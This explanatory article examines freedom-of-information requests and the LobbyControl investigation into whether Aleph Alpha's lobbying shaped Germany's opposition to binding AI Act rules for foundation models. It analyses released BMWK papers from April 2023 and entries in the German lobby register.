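# FragDenStaat freedom-of-information requests on German AI Act lobbying

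## Germany, Aleph Alpha and the dispute over foundation models

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (AI). While the EU institutions negotiated it between 2021 and 2024, people asked German federal ministries for records of their dealings with AI companies. They used Germany's freedom-of-information law, the Informationsfreiheitsgesetz (IFG), which gives everyone a right to official records, with exemptions. Aleph Alpha, a start-up from Heidelberg, attracted most of the attention. It built large AI models, and late in the negotiations the German government opposed binding rules for models of that kind.

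Some of the records are public on FragDenStaat ("ask the state"), a non-profit website where anyone can send an information request to a public body and publish the reply. LobbyControl, a German non-profit that investigates lobbying and campaigns for transparency rules, drew on internal ministry papers and company lobby papers in an investigation it published in March 2024. Both the requests and the investigation concern whether lobbying had anything to do with the government's opposition.

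### Duties that depend on use

The AI Act sets stricter rules for AI systems that pose a higher risk of harm to society, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. It bans a few practices, places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems and leaves most other systems with light duties or none.

The Bundesregierung (2023), Germany's federal government, told the Left Party in a written answer in the Bundestag, the German parliament, that the AI Act regulates products and that its annex lists high-risk systems by area of use. Whether a system counts as high-risk therefore depends largely on what it is used for. The government had four AI projects under way in a police IT programme and expected that some of them would probably count as high-risk.

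This design suits software with one purpose, such as a program that sorts job applications, because its maker knows at the time of sale what customers will do with it. A foundation model is a large AI model that developers can adapt to many uses, so its maker does not know this. The chatbot ChatGPT can run on OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, and other companies can build a legal research tool or a customer service system on the same model. The European Parliament's draft described foundation models as trained "on broad data at scale" and said each one can be "reused in countless downstream AI or general purpose AI systems", as quoted in the law firm Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*. The Council, where the member states sit, had used the term "general purpose AI system", as the law firm Clifford Chance noted in *EU AI Act* (2023). The final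 Act uses "general-purpose AI model".

If duties depend only on use, they fall on the company that turns the model into a hiring or police tool, and the company that trained the model may have none. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, argued against that outcome at a press briefing on 7 December 2023, which Science Media Center Germany published as *AI Act* (2023). She compared foundation models to clay. The supplier must make sure the clay is not poisonous, knowing that others will shape it into vases and ashtrays, but those who shape it and those who buy the vase have responsibilities too. She wanted rules for foundation models as well as their applications, because a flaw in a model spreads to every application built on it. She also said that if a model had too many uses for its maker to foresee the risks, as some objected, the technology would be high-risk by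 definition.

In August 2023 the German government rejected a blanket high-risk label for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) and wanted to keep to rules for particular areas. But it was still examining requirements specific to such systems. These had to be proportionate and workable along the chain from model to application, without discouraging companies from developing generative AI in Europe. The government's answer did not rule out binding duties for the makers of models. In November, Germany joined France and Italy in opposing such duties in a non-paper, an unofficial position paper that governments circulate during negotiations. Any account of lobbying has to explain, or at least be consistent with, what happened in those three months.

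### From proposal to law

The European Commission proposes an EU law of this kind, and the Parliament and the Council each adopt a position on the proposal. The three then settle the text in closed negotiations called trilogues. The dates below come from the Council of the EU and, for the steps it leaves out, from K&L Gates' *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024).

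| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council adopts its position |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position, with duties for foundation models, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions; trilogues follow |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach a political deal after three days of talks |
| 2 February 2024 | The member states' ambassadors in Brussels approve the final text |
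| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the final text |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council gives its final approval |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |

The Commission wrote its proposal a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared in late November 2022, and the Council adopted its position days after the release. Foundation models therefore became a leading issue only once the main design of the law was in place. Parliament's version, adopted in June 2023, was the first of the three to put specific duties on them. The period that matters most for the German records is the roughly six months from that vote to the deal in December.

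Most of the Act's rules have applied since 2 August 2026. In June 2026 the Council gave final approval to delaying the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those inside other products.

### Aleph Alpha in 2023

Jonas Andrulis, who had worked at Apple, founded Aleph Alpha in 2019 and was its chief executive during the negotiations. In April 2022 the company released Luminous, a model that could process text and images in five languages. By November 2023 Luminous was a family of three models with 13, 30 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), according to SiliconANGLE's *HPE, SAP back $500M+ funding round for language model developer Aleph Alpha* (2023). Aleph Alpha sold to companies and public authorities, and its selling point was "sovereign" AI, which customers could use without depending on an American supplier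 or handing over sensitive data.

Aleph Alpha was a small company. Bergen's Bloomberg profile, *This German startup is Europe's best hope for developing AI advancement outside* (2024), put its staff at around 60 people after the funding round of late 2023. The company had projected sales of €5.9 million for that year but made slightly less than €1 million.

Aleph Alpha became politically important after ChatGPT came out, because German politicians and investors wanted a domestic alternative and there were few other candidates. In preparing a hearing on generative AI for 24 May 2023, the Bundestag's digital committee cited an estimate that almost three quarters of large foundation models came from the United States and another 15 percent from China, and asked what Germany and Europe should do to avoid complete dependence. Andrulis answered in his written statement to the committee, *Schriftliche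 Stellungnahme von Jonas Andrulis*. According to Bergen, he was also meeting frequently with Chancellor Olaf Scholz, and appeared in public with the economics minister, Robert Habeck, to promote "AI made in Europe". The business newspaper *Handelsblatt* put him on its cover and wrote that all of Europe should hope for his success. Ludwig Ensthaler, the company's first investor, wondered whether the cover was a joke. He thought well of the company's progress but did not think it had earned that kind of coverage.

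On 6 November 2023, about a month before the political deal on the AI Act, Aleph Alpha (2023) announced that it had raised more than 500 million US dollars. The lead investors were Bosch Ventures, the Schwarz Group (owner of the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland) and Ipai, an AI business park in Heilbronn. The software company SAP also invested. Habeck stood beside Andrulis for the announcement.

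Aleph Alpha's release mentioned research money and commitments for joint business but gave no amounts for either. During the last weeks of the trilogues, politicians and the public had only the headline number. The breakdown became public later. The Decoder's *German AI startup Aleph Alpha breaks down 500 million investment package* (2024) lists €110 million in equity, €300 million in research funding and €60 million in order commitments, €470 million in all. Less than a quarter of the total was investment in exchange for shares. The research money was a ten-year grant from the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, according to Bergen.

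Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, estimated at the Science Media Center Germany briefing that complying with rules like Parliament's would add about 1 percent to the cost of developing a top-class foundation model, which was about €60 million. He cited a new study by The Future Society, a think tank on AI governance. Hacker concluded that Aleph Alpha and its French rival Mistral could manage compliance, especially since the rules mostly required things that careful developers already did.

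One percent of €60 million is €600,000, which is small compared with the equity Aleph Alpha had just raised but large compared with a year's sales of under €1 million. The estimate leaves out any harm the company might have feared from delay or legal uncertainty, but it weakens the argument that the duties would have threatened the company's existence.

In 2024 Aleph Alpha stopped trying to outperform the models of OpenAI and Meta and turned to software that helps companies and authorities use AI models, its own or other firms'. Andrulis stepped down as chief executive in October 2025, heise online reported in *Schwarz Group secures more power at Aleph Alpha*. In April 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere agreed to buy the start-up, according to Mukherjee and Pasquini of Reuters. The two companies signed the final agreement on 16 September 2026, subject to regulatory approval, Cohere announced.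 Aleph Alpha still builds specialised models, and in early October it presented one called Kolibri for public administration and industry, the Pforzheimer-Zeitung reported in *Aleph Alpha* (2026).

### How Germany forms its position

The German government, a coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats, represented the country in the Council, and its ministries had to agree on a common position before anyone could present it in Brussels. Two ministries led jointly on the AI Act: the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Climate Action (BMWK), under Habeck, a Green, and the Federal Ministry of Justice, under Marco Buschmann, a Free Democrat. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport (BMDV), under the Free Democrat Volker Wissing, also took part. Habeck, who presented Aleph Alpha's funding round with Andrulis, therefore also headed one of the two ministries leading Germany's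 work on the law that would regulate the company's models. That overlap is a good reason to examine the records, but it is not evidence that the company changed the government's position.

The public could follow only the outline of Germany's position. The Council adopted its text unanimously in December 2022, and Germany added a declaration about points it still wanted to improve. In August 2023 the federal government told the Left Party that the text and the declaration were the basis for its position in the later talks. Beyond that, it decided at short notice, as possible compromises came up in the Council. Asked whether makers of generative AI should have to disclose their use of copyrighted training data, as Parliament wanted, the government replied that it was still coordinating its view. It answered several other questions by saying that its review was continuing. Some of this is ordinary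 caution during a negotiation, but it meant that two months into the trilogues, members of the Bundestag could not find out what their government wanted on some of the main points in dispute.

The trilogues were also hard to follow. Insurance Journal's *Here's What's Next for the EU's Landmark Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) reported that a week after the December 2023 deal, the only public document was a press release with the broad points, while government officials had received a more detailed email. Much of the exact wording was not yet settled. Hacker expected technical meetings to run until about 9 February 2024, with specialist staff adjusting individual articles, often without the elected members present.

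Germany also has a lobby register, in which those who lobby the Bundestag or the federal government must disclose their spending and aims. Aleph Alpha first registered on 17 August 2023, two months after Parliament's vote. Its current entry, Lobbyregister's *Aleph Alpha GmbH* (2026), lists lobbying costs of between €50,001 and €60,000 for 2025 and staff time equal to half a full-time post. The company belongs to the digital industry association Bitkom and the AI industry association KI-Bundesverband. Its listed aims include implementing the AI Act with little bureaucracy.

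These figures cannot be used as estimates for 2023, when the company was most prominent and the law was still being negotiated. The entry also contains no meeting dates or officials' names. An outsider who wants those details, or wants to know what a company asked of a ministry and what the ministry thought of it, has to request the ministry's calendars, briefing notes and correspondence under the IFG.

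## What the requests asked for and what was released

### How a request works

Under the defence ministry (BMVg)'s internal rules on the IFG, the right to official records does not depend on nationality or place of residence, and applicants do not have to show why they need the information. The law itself, the *Gesetz zur Regelung des Zugangs zu Informationen des Bundes* (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, 2005), covers every record that serves an official purpose, however it is stored, but not drafts and notes that officials do not intend to put on file.

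The authority should grant access within a month. Simple information is free. The authority charges a fee for anything else, which must be low enough for people to effectively use the right of access. If only part of a record is exempt, the authority must release the rest, unless separating the two would take disproportionate work. In practice, it blacks out the exempt passages.

Requests that affect a company's interests take longer. If there are signs that the company has a legitimate interest in secrecy, the ministry must give it a month to comment. The ministry then sends its decision to the company too, and must normally wait to release anything until the company can no longer challenge the decision. This can add about two months even if nobody goes to court.

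An applicant who gets a refusal can file an objection with the ministry and then sue. Anyone who thinks an authority has violated their right to information can also turn to the Federal Commissioner for Freedom of Information, who is the data protection commissioner as well.

BMWK's decision letter of 21 March 2022, *Zugang zu amtlichen Informationen nach dem Informationsfreiheitsgesetz (IFG)* (2022), is a fairly ordinary example. On 16 February, an applicant had asked for records of several contacts in December 2021: Habeck's phone calls with car industry executives about plug-in hybrids, his first meeting with the president of the Federation of German Industries (BDI), and a meeting between Franziska Brantner, a parliamentary state secretary at the ministry, and the company Polysecure. The ministry released what it had on the calls and the BDI meeting, but it had no official information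 on the Polysecure meeting.

In its letter, the ministry gave the date and topic of Brantner's meeting with Polysecure and noted that the company had asked for it, but the ministry had nothing on file about the meeting. An empty reply to a request about Aleph Alpha would therefore not prove that no meeting took place.

The ministry charged €40 and gave the applicant a month to object. It also put its own costs at €40, but the working time it listed, three hours at €45 and one at €60, comes to €195. The fee scale for this kind of release ran from €30 to €50, so the applicant paid about a fifth of the cost of the work.

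Other applicants had a harder time. *Klage* (Pink, 2022), a complaint to the Berlin Administrative Court, describes a request that a man sent to the economics ministry through FragDenStaat in July 2021. He asked for all documents on the ministry's meetings that year with ZVEI, the electrical industry association. He used a form from a campaign by FragDenStaat and abgeordnetenwatch, another transparency group. The campaign encouraged people to ask ministries about lobby meetings because the new lobby register would not list them.

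The ministry warned him the same day that the fee could reach the top of the scale. He narrowed the request to whether any meetings had taken place, when, and on what occasion. The ministry repeated its warning twice, refused the request in November and rejected his objection in February 2022. It argued that the campaign, with about 800 other requests to various ministries, aimed to overload the government until it changed the lobby register. It also called the request too vague because it named an association but no subject, and said staff could not find the answer by searching the file index electronically. Pink replied for her client that a meeting with a named association is easy to identify, and that people who have never seen a file cannot be expected to name the documents in it.

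This account comes from the claimant's complaint, which does not show how the court ruled. Eight months passed between the first request and the lawsuit, longer than the time between Parliament's vote on foundation models and the political deal on the AI Act. If BMWK had handled a June 2023 request about Aleph Alpha the same way, the applicant would still have been waiting when negotiators reached that deal.

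The right to request information may soon be restricted. In July 2026 Germany's governing coalition agreed that media and organisations should lose their claim to information under the IFG and that requests could become expensive, according to *Punkt 32 der Koalitionsbeschlüsse hat es in sich* (Volmer 2026). *Innenminister will Informationsfreiheit durch die Hintertür einschränken* (Reuter 2026) reported on 5 November that, after unexpectedly strong protest, the interior ministry tried to put the restrictions into a bill on critical infrastructure. The data protection commissioner called the plans legally questionable, according to *Dobrindts Pläne sind „Angriff auf die Pressefreiheit“* (Reuter 2026). If they become law, an organisation such as LobbyControl could no longer rely on the IFG in its own name.

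### Exemptions for negotiations and company papers

Several exemptions could apply to records on the AI Act.

| Section of the IFG | What the authority can withhold | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 no. 1(a) | Information that could harm international relations | No time limit |
| 3 no. 3(a) | Information that would compromise the necessary confidentiality of international negotiations | Only while the harm lasts |
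| 3 no. 3(b) | Information that would interfere with the deliberations of authorities | Only while the harm lasts |
| 3 no. 7 | Information that someone supplied in confidence | Only while that party still has an interest in confidentiality |
| 4 | Drafts of decisions and work that directly prepares them | Only while early release would defeat the decision; outside opinions and statements normally do not count |
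| 5 | Personal data | Open if the person consents or the applicant's interest outweighs theirs; names of the officials handling a matter are normally open |
| 6 | Trade secrets | Open only if the company consents |

A company's lobby paper should be easier to obtain than a ministry's assessment of it, because section 4 does not normally protect outside statements. The company can still argue that it sent the paper in confidence or that the paper contains trade secrets. A demand for lighter regulation would hardly qualify as a trade secret, but sales figures or technical details might. The company can block the release of any that do, because section 6 does not let the ministry weigh trade secrets against the public interest.

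The ministry's own assessment is the kind of record that the exemption for deliberations protects. BMWK used that exemption to refuse another FragDenStaat request in *Zugang zu amtlichen Informationen*, a letter dated 21 April 2022. The applicant had asked how far the government had got with its plans for a data institute. BMWK answered, without charging a fee, that the ministries involved were still at an early stage and that releasing papers would interfere with their deliberations. The IFG requires a ministry that refuses a request to state whether and when access is likely to become possible, but this letter does not.

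The government was still working out parts of its position on generative AI in August 2023, so BMWK could have given much the same answer to a request about foundation models that autumn. That answer would be harder to defend today, because the negotiations are over and the exemptions for deliberations and for the confidentiality of negotiations apply only while disclosure would do harm.

### A release without a known request

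Searches found no FragDenStaat request page on Aleph Alpha or AI Act lobbying. A public folder on FragDenStaat's file server, number 857442, contains two BMWK papers from April 2023 that name the company. BMWK presumably released them in response to an IFG request, but the requester, date and wording of that request are unknown. It is also unknown whether BMWK refused part of the request, charged a fee or consulted Aleph Alpha. Nothing in the two papers connects them to LobbyControl or any other applicant.

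The request's wording is missing, which limits what anyone can conclude from the folder. If the applicant asked only about the event the papers describe, there was no reason for the folder to include papers about the AI Act. If the applicant asked for every contact with Aleph Alpha, the ministry either withheld a lot or had little on file.

### The round table of April 2023

Both papers concern a round table on large AI models. The first, BMWK's *Roundtable zu großen KI-Modellen* (2023), is a memo that officials in the ministry's AI unit wrote on 13 April and marked very urgent. They sent it via Brantner to Udo Philipp, a state secretary, asking him to approve the agenda and the guests. The memo gives only Brantner's and Philipp's initials, but their names appear in the ministry's organisation chart, BMWK (2022).

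Habeck had already raised large models on 21 February at his regular round table with the 40 companies in the DAX, Germany's leading share index. The AI unit then suggested a separate event, partly in response to a feasibility study for LEAM (Large European AI Models), an initiative of the KI Bundesverband. The association's *KIBV Statement KI Aktionsplan BMBF* (2023) notes that BMWK commissioned the study, which the association used to argue that German AI companies needed dedicated computing infrastructure. On 30 March Philipp and Brantner decided to hold the round table as soon as possible.

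The officials planned a video call on 20 April, from 16:00 to 16:45. They wanted to invite top executives from ten DAX companies that were active in the BDI's working group on AI, along with "relevant start-ups such as Merantix Momentum, Lengoo and Aleph Alpha". The memo does not name the ten companies. The officials aimed to convince company leaders that large models mattered for their competitiveness, and to find out what the companies thought and planned. The ministry needed that information to decide what to do about the LEAM proposals. The officials also advised publicising the event.

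The second paper, BMWK's *KI-Roundtable zu großen KI-Modellen* (2023), is a briefing of 18 April that prepared Philipp and Brantner for the call. It allots them five minutes to welcome the guests and the KI-Bundesverband five minutes for an opening talk on the economic potential of large models and the challenges for German and European business. Thirty minutes of discussion and five minutes of closing remarks follow. If all ten large companies and the three start-ups came, each had a little over two minutes to speak. Aleph Alpha could not have argued much of a case in that time, but the KI-Bundesverband, to which it belonged, had five minutes.

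Most of the briefing is about how far Germany had fallen behind. According to the LEAM study, 73 percent of large AI models since 2017 came from the United States and 15 percent from China. The officials compared Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI with the €28 million in venture capital that Aleph Alpha had raised. They also listed the AI Index Report's figures for private AI investment in 2022: $47 billion in the United States, $13 billion in China, $4 billion in the United Kingdom and $2 billion in Germany.

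BMWK took its figures on models from the LEAM study, which the ministry had paid for and an industry association had presented. The figures may well be right, but the source had an interest in the matter, as the study recommended that the state help with coordination and money. The same association then gave the opening talk. The shares match those the Bundestag's digital committee cited a month later, before its hearing on generative AI. If the committee took them from the LEAM study, parliament and the ministry were both relying on one industry source.

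The officials concluded from the numbers that Germany and Europe could become dependent on American models, which would threaten "digital sovereignty" and the competitiveness of the whole economy. German companies would have to share sensitive data with foreign suppliers and would find it hard to switch suppliers, and people trained in Germany might move abroad. The officials drafted closing remarks in which Philipp and Brantner were to say they feared German companies would become mere users of products from large US corporations, "which then set the rules". According to the draft, there was still time to catch up, but companies had to invest quickly, in their own interest.

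In April 2023, BMWK wanted companies to invest in large models but was not ready to promise them any support. The LEAM study had called for state co-financing, but the officials doubted that the budget had room for it. They advised Philipp and Brantner not to bring up a state contribution themselves. If a guest asked, the two could reply that the ministry was checking whether and how far support was possible and was also talking to the federal states.

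Aleph Alpha appears three times in the two papers: in the memo's list of possible guests, in the figure for venture capital, and in a passage that calls its Luminous model "relatively successful". The papers contain no request from the company and none of its views on regulation.

The AI Act appears once, in the BMWK briefing. The officials wrote that without foundation models of their own, Germany and Europe would have less influence over the quality of such models, their language and how they deal with regulatory requirements, and added the German name of the AI Act in brackets. They did not object to the requirements or discuss whether makers of foundation models should have duties. The questions they drafted for the discussion were about how companies saw the technology, whether they already used it and what risks the American lead posed for them, and none concerned regulation.

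The call was planned for eight weeks before Parliament adopted its duties for foundation models, and about seven months before Germany, France and Italy opposed such duties in their non-paper. Both papers were written to prepare for the call, so they contain no account of the discussion. The officials finished the briefing before they had the list of participants. A note on the briefing's first page, dated 21 April, confirms that Philipp had received it but does not show who joined the call or what Aleph Alpha said, if it took part.

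The papers point to other records. The officials cited an earlier submission on the LEAM study by its register number, S-230309-044, and announced separate proposals on publicity and on LEAM. A new applicant could ask for these directly, which would make it hard for BMWK to repeat its objection from the ZVEI case that the request named no particular matter.

### Papers on AI tools for the administration

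Aleph Alpha also appears in papers on FragDenStaat's server from the Federal Ministry of Education and Research (BMBF) about AI tools for the ministry's own staff. In November 2023, the Bundestag's budget committee had asked BMBF for a plan to use AI to raise productivity. In a paper of 6 December, BMBF (2023) called direct access to products such as ChatGPT or F13 desirable. An innovation lab of the state of Baden-Württemberg had developed F13 with Aleph Alpha, using the company's language models. The software could search public information, summarise documents and turn a 20-page parliamentary paper into a two-page note for a ministry's leadership. A function for writing prose from bullet points was still in internal testing.

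The federal interior ministry's AI advisory centre had announced that federal authorities might get test access to F13 from December, and BMBF officials wanted to request it as soon as possible. They wrote the paper in the week of the political deal on the AI Act, but mentioned the Act only to say that it was about to be adopted and that their plan should take it into account.

A paper of 23 April 2024 (BMBF, 2024) discusses a shared AI platform that the federal government's IT centre was building. Officials expected it to offer "high-quality language models such as GPT 4 or (probably) Luminous from Aleph Alpha". It was to run first in Microsoft's cloud and later on the government's own hardware. An overview of the ministry's AI projects from 14 June 2024 (BMBF, 2024) does not mention Aleph Alpha.

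The 2023 and April 2024 papers concern procurement. They show that federal officials saw Aleph Alpha as a possible supplier while the AI Act was being completed, which gave the company another reason to stay in touch with the government. They contain nothing about what Aleph Alpha wanted from the law or about Germany's position in Brussels.

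## How LobbyControl and the press used the records

The released ministry files contain none of Aleph Alpha's demands for the AI Act, but LobbyControl had papers containing such demands. It presented its findings on 12 March 2024, the day before the European Parliament's final vote, with Corporate Europe Observatory, a lobbying watchdog in Brussels, and the Observatoire des Multinationales in France. Corpwatchers' *Trojan horses* (2024) pointed readers to English, German and French versions of the findings.

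### The claims about Germany

Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) wrote the English version, which describes how the chief executives of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft travelled to Europe to lobby after Parliament voted for duties on foundation models in June 2023. But it argues that two start-ups, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, "tipped the scales". Both had access to the top of their governments and could argue that Europe needed its own AI champions.

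The German part of the argument rests on three claims. Between June and November 2023, Aleph Alpha met ministers and state secretaries twelve times, including Chancellor Scholz, Habeck and Wissing. In August 2023, the government invited Andrulis to its cabinet retreat at Meseberg, where he met all the ministers. In lobby papers that LobbyControl obtained, the company insisted that lawmakers should regulate only the applications of AI models, not the models themselves. Corporate Europe Observatory added that the German government took up this point.

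The joint press release, also published by Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), repeats the number of meetings and quotes Felix Duffy, a campaigner at LobbyControl. He said the government had "willingly opened its doors" to Aleph Alpha, and that this access led to weaker rules. Twelve meetings are good evidence of access, but their number doesn't show whether they changed the rules.

The press release also reports numbers less carefully than the article. According to the article, 78 percent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. The press release changed this to 78 percent of senior officials meeting with industry, which is a share of officials, not of meetings. The article's version is probably right, since anyone with a list of meetings can calculate it.

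### Where the claims come from

| Claim | Source named in the English article's text | Other evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twelve meetings, June to November 2023 | None | Bergen's profile mentions frequent meetings with Scholz but gives no number |
| Andrulis at the Meseberg retreat | None | None in the released files |
| Aleph Alpha wanted rules for applications only | Lobby papers that LobbyControl "obtained" | None in the released files |
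| An internal BMWK memo recommended "making the BMWK visible" | The memo, dated only to April 2023 | A matching memo is on FragDenStaat |

Corporate Europe Observatory refers readers to LobbyControl's German article for more detail. *Intellectual property for all!* (Hornschuh, 2025), an essay published by the German Authors' Rights Initiative, also cites that article. The web address in the citation mentions "new documents" showing how close Aleph Alpha was to the government, which could describe an IFG release, a leak or a written answer to the Bundestag.

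The government could easily have supplied the count of twelve meetings, because members of the Bundestag can ask for such figures. In September 2024, according to Hornschuh, it answered an opposition enquiry by disclosing more than 100 high-level meetings with Microsoft and SAP over two and a half years. Scholz attended about a dozen of them. That is an average of a little under two meetings a month for each company, compared with two a month for Aleph Alpha, which had twelve in six months. If the two counts include the same kinds of meeting, a start-up with around 60 employees met senior government figures about as often as two of the world's largest software companies did.

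Neither English text breaks the twelve meetings down by minister or topic, or identifies who asked for each one. It is unclear whether the twelve include Meseberg or Habeck's appearance with Andrulis at the funding announcement on 6 November. Some of the conversations may have been about investment or public contracts. BMWK's round table on large AI models, if it went ahead as planned, took place in April 2023, which was too early to be one of the twelve. The papers on FragDenStaat do not document any of the twelve.

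The lobby papers are harder to assess because Corporate Europe Observatory does not quote them or say how many there were, when Aleph Alpha wrote them, who received them or how LobbyControl got them. If a ministry released them under the IFG, anyone could ask for the same papers and read them in full, but if somebody leaked them, readers have to trust LobbyControl's selection. The timing fits either possibility. A ministry could have answered a request from autumn 2023 by March 2024, even after consulting the company, and a leak could have happened at any time.

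The missing dates matter more than the missing route. Saying that the government "picked up" a point from Aleph Alpha implies that the company made it first. The government told the Bundestag in August 2023 that it wanted to keep to rules for particular areas, so the company's paper could have influenced that statement if it dates from June, but not if it dates from October.

The French part of the investigation contains more direct evidence. Stanislas Polu, founder of the AI company Dust, and representatives of Mistral had dinner with President Macron. Polu later wrote on Twitter that, for the first time in his life, he had said something one week and seen the state make an announcement based on it the next. The article quotes no such statement from anyone at Aleph Alpha or in the German government.

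### "Making the BMWK visible"

According to Corporate Europe Observatory, an internal ministry memo of April 2023 advised "making the BMWK visible" on AI because the media were covering the subject so widely. Readers can check this claim against the original.

This matches a passage in the memo that BMWK officials wrote on 13 April 2023 to prepare the round table. They recommended making the ministry's "Engagement" in the field visible because of public attention to the rapid progress of AI and "die breite Berichterstattung", the broad coverage of its importance and effects. The month, reason and wording match so closely that this is almost certainly the memo in question.

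At least one of the internal papers behind the investigation is also in the public folder on FragDenStaat. This does not show that LobbyControl made the request. Another applicant may have obtained the paper and published it, or LobbyControl may have received its own copy some other way.

The English quotation is slightly shorter than the German. "Engagement" means something like commitment or active involvement, so the officials wanted to publicise what the ministry was doing about AI. They suggested a press release and social media posts immediately after the round table, but advised against going into specific content, to keep the discussion confidential. In the briefing of 18 April, BMWK officials wrote that there would be a press release and communication on social media, and that a separate proposal would follow.

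The quotation supports only the claim that officials in BMWK's AI unit wanted the public to notice that the ministry was active in a field that was constantly in the news. It does not show that they wanted to help Aleph Alpha. The memo mentions the company in the preceding paragraph, as one of three examples of start-ups to invite, but the advice on publicity has no particular connection to the company and none to the AI Act. The advice was also a recommendation by officials to a state secretary, not a decision by the ministry.

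The English article could easily give readers a stronger impression. It places the quotation right between a passage on how Aleph Alpha and other European start-ups used the excitement about AI to raise money and one on how Aleph Alpha and Mistral called for support.

The sentence Corporate Europe Observatory left out would arguably have served its case better. The officials wanted people to know that the ministry was talking to industry, but preferred not to publish what was said. An ordinary reason for this is that executives are unlikely to discuss their investment plans openly if the ministry will report them. As a result, though, the public would learn about the meeting from a press release with little in it.

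The guest list attached to the memo adds little. BMWK's *Vorschlag für eine Teilnehmerliste KI-Roundtable am 20. April* has fourteen numbered places, the first ten of them for the large companies. The only company names BMWK left legible are Siemens AG and Siemens Healthcare AG. The last four places would fit the three start-ups named in the memo and the KI-Bundesverband, but the ministry blacked out those entries. It is therefore impossible to confirm from the list that Aleph Alpha was on it, although the company's name is legible in the memo.

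### Replies and later use

Neither English text quotes Aleph Alpha or a German ministry responding to the findings. Three months earlier, in a statement of 12 December 2023, Aleph Alpha (2023) had "moderately" welcomed the political deal on the law and described itself as a long-standing supporter of moderate regulation. It thought that late changes would probably prevent overregulation in certain areas, but that many questions were still open. It also warned that stricter rules than elsewhere could put Europe at a disadvantage.

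The position LobbyControl found in the lobby papers was that the law should not regulate models at all. "Moderate" is compatible with that position if Aleph Alpha accepted rules for applications, but the statement is much less specific than what the company apparently told the government.

Corporate Europe Observatory also quotes Andrulis as saying that the current version of the Act "is fine" and that a lot of work had led to significant improvements at the end. It does not say where he said this, and it is unclear from the quotation whose work he meant.

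The English article cites press reports mainly on Mistral. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's co-founder, told *Le Monde* that his company could manage the final Act perfectly well. The technology journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether Microsoft's deal with Mistral, announced in February 2024, was already being prepared during the negotiations. He reported that many people involved had noticed Microsoft and Google lobbying less towards the end. If the large companies did leave the lobbying to Mistral, that would matter for the French part of the story, but it would not show that Aleph Alpha had a similar arrangement.

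Others repeated the findings without adding evidence. Corpwatchers wrote that the start-ups and Big Tech had "successfully captured the policy-making process", the same words Corporate Europe Observatory used. Almost a year later, in an argument about copyright and the EU's code of practice for AI companies, Hornschuh cited LobbyControl on the "worrying proximity" of big tech companies, "in particular a supposed German AI unicorn", to the highest levels of politics.

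In the summary, Hornschuh presents Aleph Alpha as an example of big tech, but the original argument depended on the difference between the two. The three groups argued that governments listened to Aleph Alpha and Mistral because they were European start-ups that might one day compete with the American companies.

### What Aleph Alpha told the lobby register

Aleph Alpha's own entries in the lobby register offer a partial check on these claims. The company's first entry, dated 17 August 2023, lists the "EU AI Act", the government's AI strategy and funding for start-ups among the subjects of its lobbying (Lobbyregister, 2023). The company stated that its staff informed members of the Bundestag, officials in the Chancellery and the ministries, and members of the government about developments in AI. This confirms that Aleph Alpha lobbied the federal government on the AI Act. The company made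 the entry in the middle of the six months in which LobbyControl counted twelve meetings, but did not state in it what it wanted.

The first entry gave no spending figure and listed 51 to 60 people as involved in lobbying. That was close to the company's entire staff, so somebody probably entered the total headcount by mistake. A later Lobbyregister entry lists lobbying costs of €30,001 to €40,000 for 2023 and staff time equal to 0.35 full-time posts, or about 14 hours in a 40-hour week.

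These sums are small for so much access. Katzemich, Eschmann and Eberhardt (2024), in *EU-Lobbyreport 2024*, a LobbyControl report on lobbying in Brussels, argue that money makes an enormous difference, partly because it determines how many contacts a lobby group can build. They put Microsoft's annual spending on EU lobbying at €7 million or more, roughly 200 times what Aleph Alpha declared in Germany. The comparison is rough because the two registers cover different institutions.

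But money cannot be the main reason Aleph Alpha met ministers so often, even if the company underreported Andrulis's own time. Duffy's remark about a government that willingly opened its doors is a better explanation, and it fits the April memo, in which officials looked for ways to show that their ministry was active on AI.

### What the register makes public now

Stricter rules for the register have applied since March 2024. LobbyControl's *Lobbyreport 2024* (2024) notes that lobbyists must now disclose much more about their aims, their funding, and who pays whom to lobby. LobbyControl raised its rating for this area from yellow to green-yellow, though it still objected to exemptions for groups such as employers' associations and trade unions.

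For example, the German start-up association's entry, Lobbyregister's *Harmonisierte und praxisorientierte Umsetzung des EU AI Act auf nationaler Ebene etablieren* (2026), lists two papers on how Germany should implement the AI Act. One is a three-page PDF that the association sent to BMWK on 25 March 2024. The KI-Bundesverband's entry, Lobbyregister (2026), includes a paper on the same subject that went to BMWK on the same day, perhaps because the ministry had asked associations for comments by then. Anyone can find out when these papers were sent, and to which ministry, without filing an IFG request. Corporate Europe Observatory left out both of these details, among others, for Aleph Alpha's lobby papers from the negotiations.

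Aleph Alpha now has to declare its aims in more detail too. According to Lobbyregister's *Einführung eines praxistauglichen Durchführungsgesetzes zum AI Act* (2026), the company wants uniform implementation across the member states and clarity about which authorities will supervise the market. It first entered this project on 28 June 2024, after the EU had adopted the law. This was the only project in its March 2025 entry, and by July 2026 the register listed four. The register has only the brief mention of the AI Act from August 2023 for the negotiations themselves.

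The new rules can cover lobbying on EU laws. In April 2024 Kira, a non-profit centre concerned with the risks of AI, listed the AI Act as a project in the register. Its entry describes its campaign to bring general-purpose AI into the law, roughly the opposite of what Aleph Alpha wanted for its models. If a company sent a ministry a paper on an EU proposal today, the public would have a reasonable chance of finding it in the register.

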